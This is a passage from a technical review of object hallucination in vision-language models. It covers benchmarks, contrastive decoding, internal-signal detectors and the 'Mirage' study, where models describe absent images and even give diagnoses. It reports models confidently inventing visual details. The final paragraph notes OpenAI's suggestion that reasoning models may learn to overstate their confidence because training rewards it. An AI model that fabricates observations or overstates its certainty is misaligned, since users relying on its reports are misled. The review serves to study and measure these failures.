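Not all papers use the corrected labels. *Mask What Matters* uses them for its COCO questions, but *SpecLook* reports its main scores on the original labels. *SpecLook* also checked 240 answers that its faster version had accepted without consulting a larger model and that were wrong according to the benchmarks' labels. RePOPE corrects or removes the label for most of them. Neuhaus and Hein found that even with the corrected labels, many models answer more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly, so they recommend adding tests with harder absent objects.

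### Attributes, relations and altered images

A model can correctly identify a dog in an image and still be wrong about what the dog is doing. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 1,004 images with questions about absent objects, attributes (an object's state, number or action) and relations (whether two objects touch). For an image of a dog lying down, for instance, one question asks whether the dog is running.

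A model could do well on one kind of question and much worse on another. Qwen-VL, one of the better models of 2023, correctly said "no" to 83.5% of the questions about absent objects, but to only 55.4% of those about contact that did not exist. MiniGPT-4 rejected 66.7% of absent objects but only 3.8% of wrong counts, such as three dogs when there were two.

Newer models show a similar gap. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* that Qwen3-VL-8B has hallucination rates of 14.0% on the existence of objects, 28.6% on attributes and 30.0% on relations.

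In AMBER, the correct answer to every question about an object's existence is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score on that part. The other two parts include questions whose answer is "yes", which such a model would get wrong.

*HallusionBench*, by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), tests whether a model's answer changes when the picture does. It contains 165 original images and 181 that people edited, often to reverse the correct answer to a question. One original shows a well-known optical illusion in which two orange circles are the same size but look different, and the model is asked whether they are the same size. If an editor makes one circle larger, a model that recognises the illusion and answers from memory will be right about the original and wrong about the edited version.

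The main score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V scored 31.4%, and the other 14 models scored below 16%. Random guessing would score 25% on questions with two versions and less on those with more. A model can do worse than guessing if it repeats the same answer when the picture changes, because that answer must be wrong for at least one version. Ordinary POPE questions cannot reveal this problem because each photograph appears in only one form.

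### Tracing an error to its cause

None of these scores shows why a particular answer was wrong. A model might miss a small object, or it might detect the object but follow the text instead. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in *DO-Bench* (April 2026) by changing one thing at a time within the same scene.

They generated 124 scenes, each containing an object that does not belong there, and edited a typical object out of each one. Each scene has ten questions. Eight use the full image, with four about the unexpected object and four about the missing one. In each set of four, the first question is neutral and the other three begin with misleading remarks of increasing confidence, such as "I suspect", "I believe" or "I am certain" that the unexpected object is not there. The picture stays the same, so any additional errors must come from the remark.

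The last two questions return to the neutral wording but are asked about cropped images, the first showing the unexpected object and its surroundings and the second showing the object alone. If the model now finds an object that it denied in the full scene, the earlier mistake was probably a failure of perception.

Two scores summarise the results:

PerceptionAbility = 100 − (D₁ + D₂) / 2

PriorRobust = 100 − (A + B) / 2

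D₁ and D₂ are the percentages of present objects that the model denies in the two cropped views. Across the four levels of remark, A is its average rate of denying present objects, and B is its average rate of affirming absent ones. Both averages give the first and last levels half weight. If the denial rates at the four levels were 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, A would be (5 + 20 + 40 + 30) / 3, or about 32%.

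| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 29% | 89 | 8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 70% | 85 | 66 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 73% | 88 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 88 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 89 | 81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 93 | 91 |

InstructBLIP and GPT-5.2 recognised objects in close-up about equally often, but differed greatly in how easily a remark in the prompt could sway them. Larger models were not reliably harder to sway, since the largest InternVL2.5 model was slightly easier to sway than the 8B version. When told with certainty that a visible object was absent, the smaller InternVL2.5-4B nearly always denied that it was there, even when the picture showed little else.

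The scores don't separate the causes as clearly as their names suggest. A model that always said "yes" would get 100 on PerceptionAbility, because that score counts only denials. It would get 50 on PriorRobust, so InstructBLIP's score of 8 means the remarks misled it in both directions. PriorRobust also includes errors under the neutral wording, so a model with a constant error rate of 40% would score 60 even if the remarks had no effect.

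The error rates at each level are better evidence. Wang and colleagues tested four InternVL2.5 models on every combination of remark level and crop. Cropping reduced denials at each level, and a stronger remark increased them in each view, which supports treating the two as separate influences. The trends were the same on 50 real photographs. But because the pressure in these questions comes from a statement in the prompt, a low PriorRobust score shows that a misleading user can sway the model, and is only indirect evidence about the language prior the model acquired in training.

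### Whether yes-or-no answers predict free description

Li and colleagues checked whether two models' POPE answers agreed with their own captions. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 and mentioned five of them. It also answered "yes" about 961 of the 1,034 objects that its captions did mention. The models rarely contradicted themselves, though InstructBLIP's captions were so short that they left little room for contradiction. The check also leaves out the most important question, whether a model that says an absent object is present when asked would also mention that object in a description.

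AMBER tests yes-or-no questions and image descriptions on the same images. The nine models rank similarly on both tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between their F1 on the questions and their rate of invented objects in the descriptions. Much of the agreement comes from GPT-4V, which was best at both tasks, and mPLUG-Owl, which was worst at both.

Between those extremes, the order is less consistent. InstructBLIP had a higher F1 than CogVLM on the questions (81.7% against 72.3%), but more of its descriptions contained an invented object (38.2% against 23.6%). The original LLaVA answered "no" to only 4.4% of questions about absent objects, but 88.5% of the objects in its descriptions were real.

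One likely reason is that the question names the object. A model with a strong yes-bias will answer yes when asked whether there is a fork, but might never have mentioned a fork unprompted. Length has the opposite effect, because one invented detail can lead to another in a caption, while a yes-or-no answer is too short for that to happen.

Models that differ little on yes-or-no questions can differ widely on other kinds. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated on 18.0% of yes-or-no questions and LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B on 21.3%. On questions that required a free answer, the rates were 38.1% and 62.1%, so the gap between the models grew from about 3 points to 24. Both models faced the same two sets of questions, but the sets contain different questions, so the rise in the rates cannot be attributed entirely to the format.

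Qwen3-VL-8B, a recent model, answers about 89% of POPE questions correctly. Yet Wang and Lai found that 46% of its long captions named an object that was not in the picture, even after they removed CHAIR's miscounts.

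## Detecting and suppressing absent objects from a model's internal signals

CHAIR and POPE both require a list of the objects in each image. Ordinary photographs don't come with one, so researchers have looked for signs of hallucination in the numbers a VLM computes as it writes. These include the probability of each word, the attention weights from that word to the image, and the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the network. A reliable sign would let a program flag an absent object, or stop the model from naming it, without labels.

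### Visual contrastive decoding

One early method skips detection and changes the word scores directly. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, started from the observation that a degraded image makes a model rely more on its language prior. As they added noise to a picture of a black banana, the probability of "black" fell and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) therefore runs the model twice at each step, once with the real image and once with a noisy copy, and combines the results:

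adjusted score = (1 + α) · score with real image − α · score with noisy image

The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The constant α sets the strength of the contrast, and its default is 1.

Suppose a photograph shows a notebook on a desk but no laptop, and the model's next word will be either "notebook" or "laptop."

| Word | Real image | Noisy image | Adjusted score |
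|---|---|---|---|
| notebook | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| laptop | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

The adjustment changes the more likely word from "laptop", at 62%, to "notebook", at 69%. The method works here because the noise lowered the score of "notebook" by 1.5 and that of "laptop" by only 0.2. If the drops were swapped, the same formula would raise "laptop" from 62% to 86%.

The subtraction can also give implausible words high scores. If "giraffe" scored −3 with the real image and −10 with the noisy one, its adjusted score would be 4.0, the highest of the three. VCD therefore applies a plausibility cut-off, considering only words whose probability, given the real image, is at least a tenth of the most likely word's. "Giraffe" is 0.4% as probable as "laptop", so the cut-off excludes it.

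On the adversarial POPE questions for COCO, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 80.9%. Recall rose from 72.8% to 83.3%, but precision fell from 83.1% to 79.5%. These figures imply that the model answered "yes" for about 22% of absent objects, up from 15%. It therefore hallucinated more in the strict sense, and its accuracy improved only because it also recognised more of the objects that were present. VCD did reduce hallucination in InstructBLIP, where the implied rate fell from about 27% to 20%.

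### Where the gains came from

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, traced most of VCD's success on POPE to two side effects. The first is a shift towards "yes". LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to only 39.2% of the random COCO questions, where the correct share is 50%. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about GQA, another image collection, the model already answered "yes" too often, at 54.0%. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

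VCD relies on the assumption that the noisy image causes hallucinations, which the subtraction then removes. In these tests, the noisy image mostly made the model answer "no", so subtracting the resulting scores pushed the answer towards "yes". Telling the model to answer "yes" where possible produced similar gains.

The other side effect comes from the cut-off. Leng and colleagues compared VCD with sampling, which picks each answer at random in proportion to its probability. In one example from Yin and colleagues, the model was asked about an absent cell phone and gave "no" a probability of 91.2%, so sampling would wrongly answer "yes" the other 8.8% of the time. The cut-off excludes "yes", which makes the answer always right even without contrasting images. Adding only the cut-off to ordinary sampling produced nearly all of VCD's improvement.

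Yin and colleagues' conclusion that contrastive decoding does not meaningfully reduce hallucination is probably right about VCD but too broad for the whole family of methods. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one object from the image and four absent ones, and compared the scores before any cut-off. VCD, which adds noise to the image, favoured the object that was present on only 41.6% of the questions. It corrected 62 wrong answers and made 100 correct ones wrong. AvisC, which alters the model's internal representation of the image, favoured the object that was present on 98.3% of the questions, correcting 255 answers and making 15 wrong.

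Tripling α amplified both patterns, lowering VCD's accuracy from 69.2% to 63.3% and raising AvisC's from 83.1% to 87.2%. The subtraction can therefore work, provided the altered input weakens the real object more than the invented one. This can depend on the model. According to *CONCOR*, ICD, which distorts the instruction instead of the image, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 71.1% to 77.5% but lowered InstructBLIP-13B's from 21.8% to 12.8%.

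### How detectors score a word

A detector scores how likely each object word in a caption is to be invented, without changing the caption. The simplest detectors use the model's confidence, flagging a word if it had a low probability or if the probability was spread over many candidates (high entropy). Others add up the attention from the word to the image patches, assuming that the model relies little on the image when it invents an object. A third group compares hidden states and flags a word if its hidden state is unlike those of all the image patches.

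The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen invented object above a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

*What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a hallucination detector that subtracts each token's log-probability without the image from its log-probability with it, and flags tokens for which the difference is small. On 50 COCO images, the detector's AUROC was 0.588, only slightly better than guessing. Entropy and confidence scored 0.380 and 0.401, worse than guessing, although both do much better in larger tests that score only object words.

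They found that the average difference in LLaVA's captions fell from 0.39 in the first half to 0.07 in the second. Invented objects cluster late in captions, so any signal that fades as the text goes on will appear to detect them.

### HaloProbe and the problem of position

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, April 2026) showed that averaging attention to the image over whole captions gives a misleading comparison between invented and real objects. In 5,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image declined with position in the caption. At most individual positions, the model attended to the image as much for invented objects as for real ones, or more, even though the average over whole captions is lower for invented objects.

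Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that real objects receive 0.30 units of attention early in a caption and 0.10 late, while invented objects receive 0.32 and 0.12. If 80% of the real objects come early and 80% of the invented ones come late, the averages are 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones, even though invented objects receive more attention both early and late.

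Repetition also distorts the comparison. A first mention receives more attention than later ones, and captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. Among first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention between real and invented objects largely disappeared.

HaloProbe handles these factors with two small networks. One estimates the probability f that an object is real from internal signals, including the attention of individual heads. Its training data contain equal numbers of real and invented objects for each combination of position and repetition, so these two features alone give it no advantage. The other network estimates the probability g that the object is real from position and repetition alone, using captions in their natural proportions. Bayes' rule combines the two:

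P(real) = f·g / [f·g + (1 − f)(1 − g)]

Suppose the internal signals make an object look doubtful, with f = 0.3. HaloProbe accepts the object if it comes early, where g might be 0.9 and the result is 0.79, but flags it if it comes late, where g might be 0.6 and the result is 0.39.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe had an AUROC of 0.935 and an accuracy of 90.0%. The best earlier method's published scores were 0.902 and 84.5%, but on a different sample of COCO images. Labeling every object real would already give an accuracy of over 84%, so 90.0% is a modest improvement. The published precision and recall, which treat real objects as the positive class, imply that HaloProbe missed about two-fifths of the invented objects and that about a quarter of the objects it flagged were real.

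Much of the detector's success also comes from position and repetition. Zohrabi and colleagues used it to mark suspect objects and had GPT-5 edit them out of LLaVA-1.5's captions. This lowered the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 51.6% to 17.6%. The share was 20.0% when the detector lacked the detailed attention features and 37.4% when it lacked position and repetition.

### Seven detectors against word position

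*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much seven other detectors depend on position. None needs a trained classifier or a second run of the model. The main tests used 5,000 COCO images and six VLMs: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The labels came from CHAIR, and each object counted only at its first mention.

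The researchers added a baseline that scores an object only by how many tokens into the caption it appears, ignoring both the picture and the meaning of the word. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models on the COCO and Objects365 datasets.

| Detector | What it measures | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position baseline | Place of the word in the caption | 0.797 | 0.660 |
| SVAR | Attention from the word to the image | 0.813 | 0.701 |
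| PAS | Attention from the word to earlier caption words | 0.812 | 0.686 |
| GLSim | Similarity of the word's hidden state to the most relevant patches and the prompt | 0.795 | 0.714 |
| Internal Confidence | Highest probability of the word when read from any single patch | 0.762 | 0.669 |
| Contextual Lens | Highest similarity of the word's hidden state to any patch | 0.732 | 0.618 |
| Entropy | Spread of probability over candidate words | 0.719 | 0.644 |
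| Negative log-likelihood | Improbability of the chosen word | 0.703 | 0.639 |

On COCO, position alone beat five of the seven detectors and came within 0.02 of the best. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, dividing the position by the caption's length scored 0.846, higher than all seven. Internal signals had a clearer advantage on some newer models. SVAR scored 0.793 on Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.739 for position, and GLSim scored 0.802 on Gemma, compared with 0.722 for position.

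A detector's scores could correlate with an object's position in the text without depending on it. To test for dependence, Chen and colleagues deleted all the complete sentences before an object's mention and recalculated its score. Deletion also removes content, so in a second version they replaced those sentences with neutral remarks of similar length, such as a comment on the picture's balanced composition. Any effect of deletion that replacement did not also have must come from position. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for about 98% of the fall in PAS's scores, 93% for SVAR, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. The dependence was weaker on the newer models, though SVAR and PAS still showed it.

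Next, the researchers kept each caption and its labels but replaced the photograph with a plain grey image. A detector that uses the picture should then do no better than chance. Entropy, negative log-likelihood and Internal Confidence fell to about chance, but SVAR and PAS kept most of their performance on both LLaVA models and on InstructBLIP. SVAR did respond to the missing picture on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma. It responded less on Qwen3.5-9B than on the older Qwen3-VL-8B, so using a newer model does not reliably fix the problem.

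The grey image also helped sort the hallucinations by likely source. If a model still predicted the invented object without the photograph, the word probably came from the language prior. In these cases, on LLaVA-1.5-13B, detectors based on attention or hidden states clearly outperformed the two based on confidence. The attention and hidden-state detectors had no consistent advantage on the remaining hallucinations, which depended on the picture.

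An object's position in a caption probably helps detect hallucination because models tend to describe large, obvious objects first and doubtful ones later. Chen and colleagues reversed this order by asking for the smallest or least obvious things first, as a blind user might reasonably do. LLaVA-1.5-13B then invented objects much earlier in its captions, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance. For a fair comparison, they scored only objects that appeared under both prompts. The drop was smaller on Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma.

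Every detector's average fell on Objects365, even though the researchers had chosen new settings for that dataset. The position baseline fell the most (by 0.137), followed by PAS (0.126), and the two confidence measures fell the least. Differences in labelling may explain part of the general decline, but the order of the losses fits the other evidence about position.

Attention and hidden states outperformed confidence in earlier papers, which took this as evidence that internal signals carry more information. Their scores cannot show this without a position baseline, and the explanation is mostly wrong for SVAR and PAS on the older models. Some internal signals do add information beyond position. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on several signals for LLaVA-1.5-13B and measured AUPRC, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is more sensitive than AUROC when hallucinations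 are rare. Position alone scored 0.51. Adding SVAR and PAS raised this only to 0.53, but adding the other five detectors brought it to 0.71.

The study did not test HaloProbe, and the two studies' AUROCs aren't comparable, because HaloProbe also scores repeated mentions, which are mostly of real objects. But HaloProbe's design gives it a similar weakness. Its estimate g comes from captions in which invented objects appear late, so a prompt that makes them appear earlier would probably cause HaloProbe to overestimate the chance that early words refer to real objects.

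### Signals that cause hallucination

A signal that correlates with hallucination can be used to detect it, but changing that signal will reduce hallucination only if the signal is a cause, or at least lies on the path from cause to error. Weak attention to the image is a doubtful candidate for such a signal. Zohrabi and colleagues reran PAI, a method that strengthens this attention. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable word, PAI cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an absent object from 51.6% to 34.5%. For Shikra, another VLM, PAI lowered the share only from 53.0% to 49.9% with greedy decoding, and raised it from 44.2% to 48.0% with beam search, which keeps several candidate captions as it generates. If weak attention were the main cause in all models, strengthening it should have helped more consistently.

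There is better evidence that unstable image features contribute to hallucination. Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, added noise to images or masked parts of them and found that LLaVA-1.6's internal representations varied more as its hallucination rate rose. One may not cause the other, since damaging an image could affect each separately. They then trained models to represent altered versions of an image similarly. After the full training, the share of invented objects in descriptions of AMBER's images fell from 8.3% to 3.1% for LLaVA-1.6 and from 5.9% to 2.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

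The drop in errors after the features were changed is stronger evidence than the correlation. But the training also pushed the models' text representations away from hallucinated captions and matched images with correct ones, so the final figures do not show how much of the improvement came from stability. Vankadaru and DuTell's experiment, which amplified selected attention heads and compared them with random ones, isolates its cause better, but it covers only conflicts between an odd picture and a strong prior.

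### True objects lost to suppression

About a quarter of HaloProbe's flags fall on real objects, so editing out everything it flags must remove some true detail. The published scores are consistent with this. After the edit, LLaVA-1.5 named far fewer invented objects, but its F1 barely changed, from 75.1% to 75.2%. Since precision rose, recall must have fallen. If precision is 1 minus CHAIRi, recall fell from about 67% to 62%. F1 alone does not show this loss, though many readers would accept it in exchange for fewer invented objects.

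Choosing between captions seems to damage them less than deleting from them. In Zohrabi and colleagues' second method, the model generated five continuations at a time, and they kept the one with the best HaloProbe score, which included a small bonus for objects classified as real. The share of captions with an absent object fell from 52.0% to 25.2%, a smaller improvement than with editing, but F1 rose from 74.6% to 76.1%. The model has to generate about five times as much text.

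A method can appear to suppress absent objects mostly because it shortens captions. Zhao and colleagues also used their score to penalise words during generation, which made the captions shorter. After adjusting for length, they counted 16.0 hallucinated tokens per 100 in LLaVA-1.5's captions with the penalty, compared with 16.2 with ordinary beam search.

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* that a model's confidence or attention reflects its own state and cannot establish that an object is present. They instead check each claim with a separate object detector, which searches for the object using four phrasings, such as "a photo of" the object. A claim passes only if the matches are strong and fall on the same part of the image. Removing the claims that failed cut the share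 of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that mentioned an absent object from 49.4% to 32.8%. The detector also makes mistakes, for example by matching a background texture, and this share, a CHAIR score, does not measure how many real objects the method removed.

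## Descriptions of images that were never supplied

CHAIR, POPE and the detectors tested against their labels all start from a photograph. In *Mirage*, published in March 2026, the Stanford group of Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked models questions about a picture without attaching one. The models usually described one anyway. The researchers call an answer a mirage if it describes visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing.

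### Phantom-0 and the mirage rate

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, birds, circuit diagrams and licence plates. One question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". The model receives the question as plain text, with no other instructions. A few questions, such as one about the phase of the moon, also make sense without a picture, so the researchers added a sentence to those telling the model to answer from the image.

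GPT-5 then judged each reply:

mirage rate = 100% − share of replies that mention a missing image or express uncertainty

The frontier models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had mirage rates of over 60% on average. Newer versions sometimes had higher rates than older ones. The researchers then added an instruction, of a kind common in evaluations, to base statements "on the visual evidence in the data". Most rates rose to between 90 and 100%, even though the instruction might have prompted the models to notice that there was no such evidence.

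The replies were often very specific. Gemini-3-Pro gave a Texas licence plate number, BYR 3342, and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the features that supposedly identified the tissue.

The mirage rate is a rough measure because it counts whatever the judge did not flag. It would count a reply that declined to give medical advice but did not mention the missing image, and it might miss one that invented a rash and called it "possibly eczema". Each category also has only ten questions, so one reply changes a model's rate in that category by ten percentage points. These problems make small differences between models unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain rates of 90% or more.

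The researchers accessed the models through developer interfaces. In the companies' own chat applications, the same models detected the missing image more often, which suggests that the applications include some safeguard. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the prompt removed this advantage. The line is false, so a model that relies on it is partly misled by the prompt, but the test is still realistic because software could report an attachment that failed to upload.

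### Two hundred requests for the same diagnosis

To see what models invent in medical cases, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and give a final diagnosis for five types of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. In every prompt, they falsely stated that one image was attached. They repeated each request 200 times, changing only the random seed.

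"Normal" was among the most frequent answers, as were replies that gave no diagnosis. But diagnoses of disease, taken together, were much more common than normal findings. They included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs treatment within hours.

Whether this is a bias depends on what the answers are compared with. Most moles are harmless, but someone who sends a photograph of one for a final diagnosis is probably worried about it, and doctors order pathology slides because they suspect disease. The published medical images that models learn from probably overrepresent disease too. Gemini-3-Pro's answers may therefore reflect the pictures that usually accompany such requests, but that would not make them safer for a patient whose upload failed. The opposite error is also dangerous. In reply to a Phantom-0 question about a chest X-ray, GPT-5 formally reported no acute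 abnormality.

### The mirage score

The second part of the study measures how many questions in existing image benchmarks a model can answer correctly without the images. This is the same blind control that *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* uses. Asadi and colleagues turn it into a ratio:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

MicroVQA has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8%) correctly without the images and scored 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without the images, was 43.8 / 61.5, or about 71%. Four models tested on six benchmarks kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy when the images were missing. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, and medical benchmarks were towards the top.

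The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. MicroVQA offers five options, so random guessing would get 20% right, which gives a mirage score of 33% when divided by GPT-5.1's accuracy with images. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers its score from 71% to 57%. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark that the study restricted to yes-or-no questions. If a model scored 70% with the images, random guessing without them would give it a mirage score of 71%.

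Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. Their own results contradict this in two cases, both involving Gemini-3-Pro. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

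### Inventing an image and answering without one

The mirage rate and the mirage score measure different things. In the benchmark tests, the prompts for multiple-choice image questions told the model to select exactly one answer, so it had to choose even if it detected that the image was missing. Its accuracy therefore shows how well the questions can be answered from the text alone, but not whether the model detected the missing image.

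A model that always reports the missing image but, if pressed, guesses well from the text would have a mirage rate of 0% and could have a mirage score of 80%. If another model described imaginary pictures in every reply and chose its options at random, its mirage rate would be 100% and its accuracy would be no better than chance.

Neither result shows that a model ignores an image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) studies this harder problem, which cannot be settled from the output alone. It compares a model's answers with and without the image, uses the comparison to label some of the with-image answers as mirage-like, and tests whether the model's internal representations predict the label. The label is only a proxy for ignoring the image, because a model might answer "yellow" to a question about a banana both with and without the photograph, even if it used the photograph when it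 had one.

### The text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, to answer questions about chest X-rays without the images. They used 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark. On ReXVQA's held-out test questions, this "super-guesser" outperformed all the frontier models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that resembled the benchmark's own, including visual findings.

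The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions. It must instead have learned patterns linking the benchmark's questions and options to the right answers. This is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA does not require reading an X-ray.

The result is much weaker evidence about the radiologists or the frontier models. The super-guesser had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, with the answers, and the radiologists had not. A person who had studied that many past exam questions might also do well without seeing the images. The result also does not show that the frontier models answered in the same way as the super-guesser.

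### Silently missing images and open guessing

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with leaving the image out without telling the model. On all three benchmarks they used, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the prompt acknowledged the missing image and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it was less accurate with this prompt in 23 subjects, more accurate in 5, and equally accurate in the other 2.

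The researchers infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question's text when told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it proceeds as if there were an image. Such patterns are plausible because naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images on both benchmarks they tried.

However, the comparison doesn't establish two mechanisms. The guessing prompt also asked the model to explain its choice, and an instruction to guess may simply lead a model to put less work into the problem. The comparison covered only one model, and Asadi and colleagues describe their account of the mechanism as inferential. There is better evidence that screening a benchmark by asking a model to guess can miss questions it would answer correctly if the prompt didn't mention the missing image. MMMU-Pro's designers had already filtered out questions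 that text-only models could solve, yet three frontier models still answered 45 to 50% of the benchmark correctly without images, where chance is 25%.

### How B-Clean filters a benchmark

B-Clean is the researchers' proposed remedy for benchmarks that already exist. It works as follows:

1. Each model in the comparison answers the whole benchmark without images.
2. The evaluator removes every question that at least one of the models answered correctly.
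3. As an optional step, the evaluator trains a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then also removes whatever that model gets right.
4. The original models answer the remaining questions with the images.

Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean, without the optional step, to three benchmarks and three models. It removed 77% of MicroVQA, 74% of MedXpertQA-MM and 75% of MMMU-Pro. The mirage scores below follow from their published counts.

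| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | With images, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 39.1% |
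| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 67.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 72.8% |

Many of the removed questions may have been good. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). With the four options of MMMU-Pro, the figure is 58%. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a benchmark even if the text of the questions contained no clues to the answers, and it would discard more with each model added.

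The filter also makes the remaining questions unusually hard, because it keeps only those that every model answered wrongly from the text alone. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score 0%, well below the 20% expected from guessing. This is probably why GPT-5.1 could fall to 15.4% on MicroVQA, and it means the fall overstates how little the model gets from images in general.

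Applying the same filter to MMMU-Pro gives good evidence that the models use images. None of the three could answer the remaining questions from the text alone, but each answered about 70% of them correctly with the images.

The order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that text had inflated the original rankings. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were nearly tied before the filter, and GPT-5.1 led afterwards by only about 10 of 514 questions. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 went from 8 points ahead of Gemini-2.5-Pro to 1 point behind. That final gap is only about 5 questions, but the loss of an 8-point lead is harder to dismiss. Gemini-3-Pro came first on every benchmark before and after the filter. The researchers advise using B-Clean only to compare the models used in the filtering.

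### Whether a mirage is a kind of hallucination

Asadi and colleagues treat mirages as different in kind from hallucinations. In their account, a hallucinating model adds false details to a situation it has otherwise understood, such as an extra object in a real photograph. In a mirage, the model is wrong about the situation itself, because it responds as if it had received a picture when none was supplied. They add that the model may still choose the right option or name the right disease.

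Despite both points, mirages are still hallucinations in the usual sense, because without an image no evidence supports any of the visual details. Under Liu and colleagues' proposed definition, an evaluator could take the conversation as the reference world. The claim that "the image shows a plaque" would then be false because the conversation contains no image. Mirages are hallucinations even when the answer is correct, since a true statement can be a hallucination in the sense used for summarisation.

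The case that mirages are a different kind of error would be more convincing if they had their own cause. The study's main evidence for a separate cause is the gap between silently removing the image and openly asking the model to guess, but this gap has simpler possible explanations. Mirages also resemble the familiar error of accepting a false premise, because a question about "this chest X-ray" implies that an X-ray was supplied.

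The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. Better vision would not prevent a mirage, but ordinary software can check whether a file has arrived before the model answers. A system can also compare the model's answer with the one it gives when the image is withheld, and treat a close match as a warning. Asadi and colleagues report that a companion system for heart images, which makes such comparisons, had a mirage rate of zero even though its component models did produce mirages. (Training a model on blank images is a separate experiment, since it changes the model itself.)

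### What the laboratories report

Seven months before the Stanford study, OpenAI reported a similar test in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). The company removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its earlier reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI presents this as a result about honesty and suggests that reasoning models may learn to overstate their confidence because doing so can earn a reward during training.

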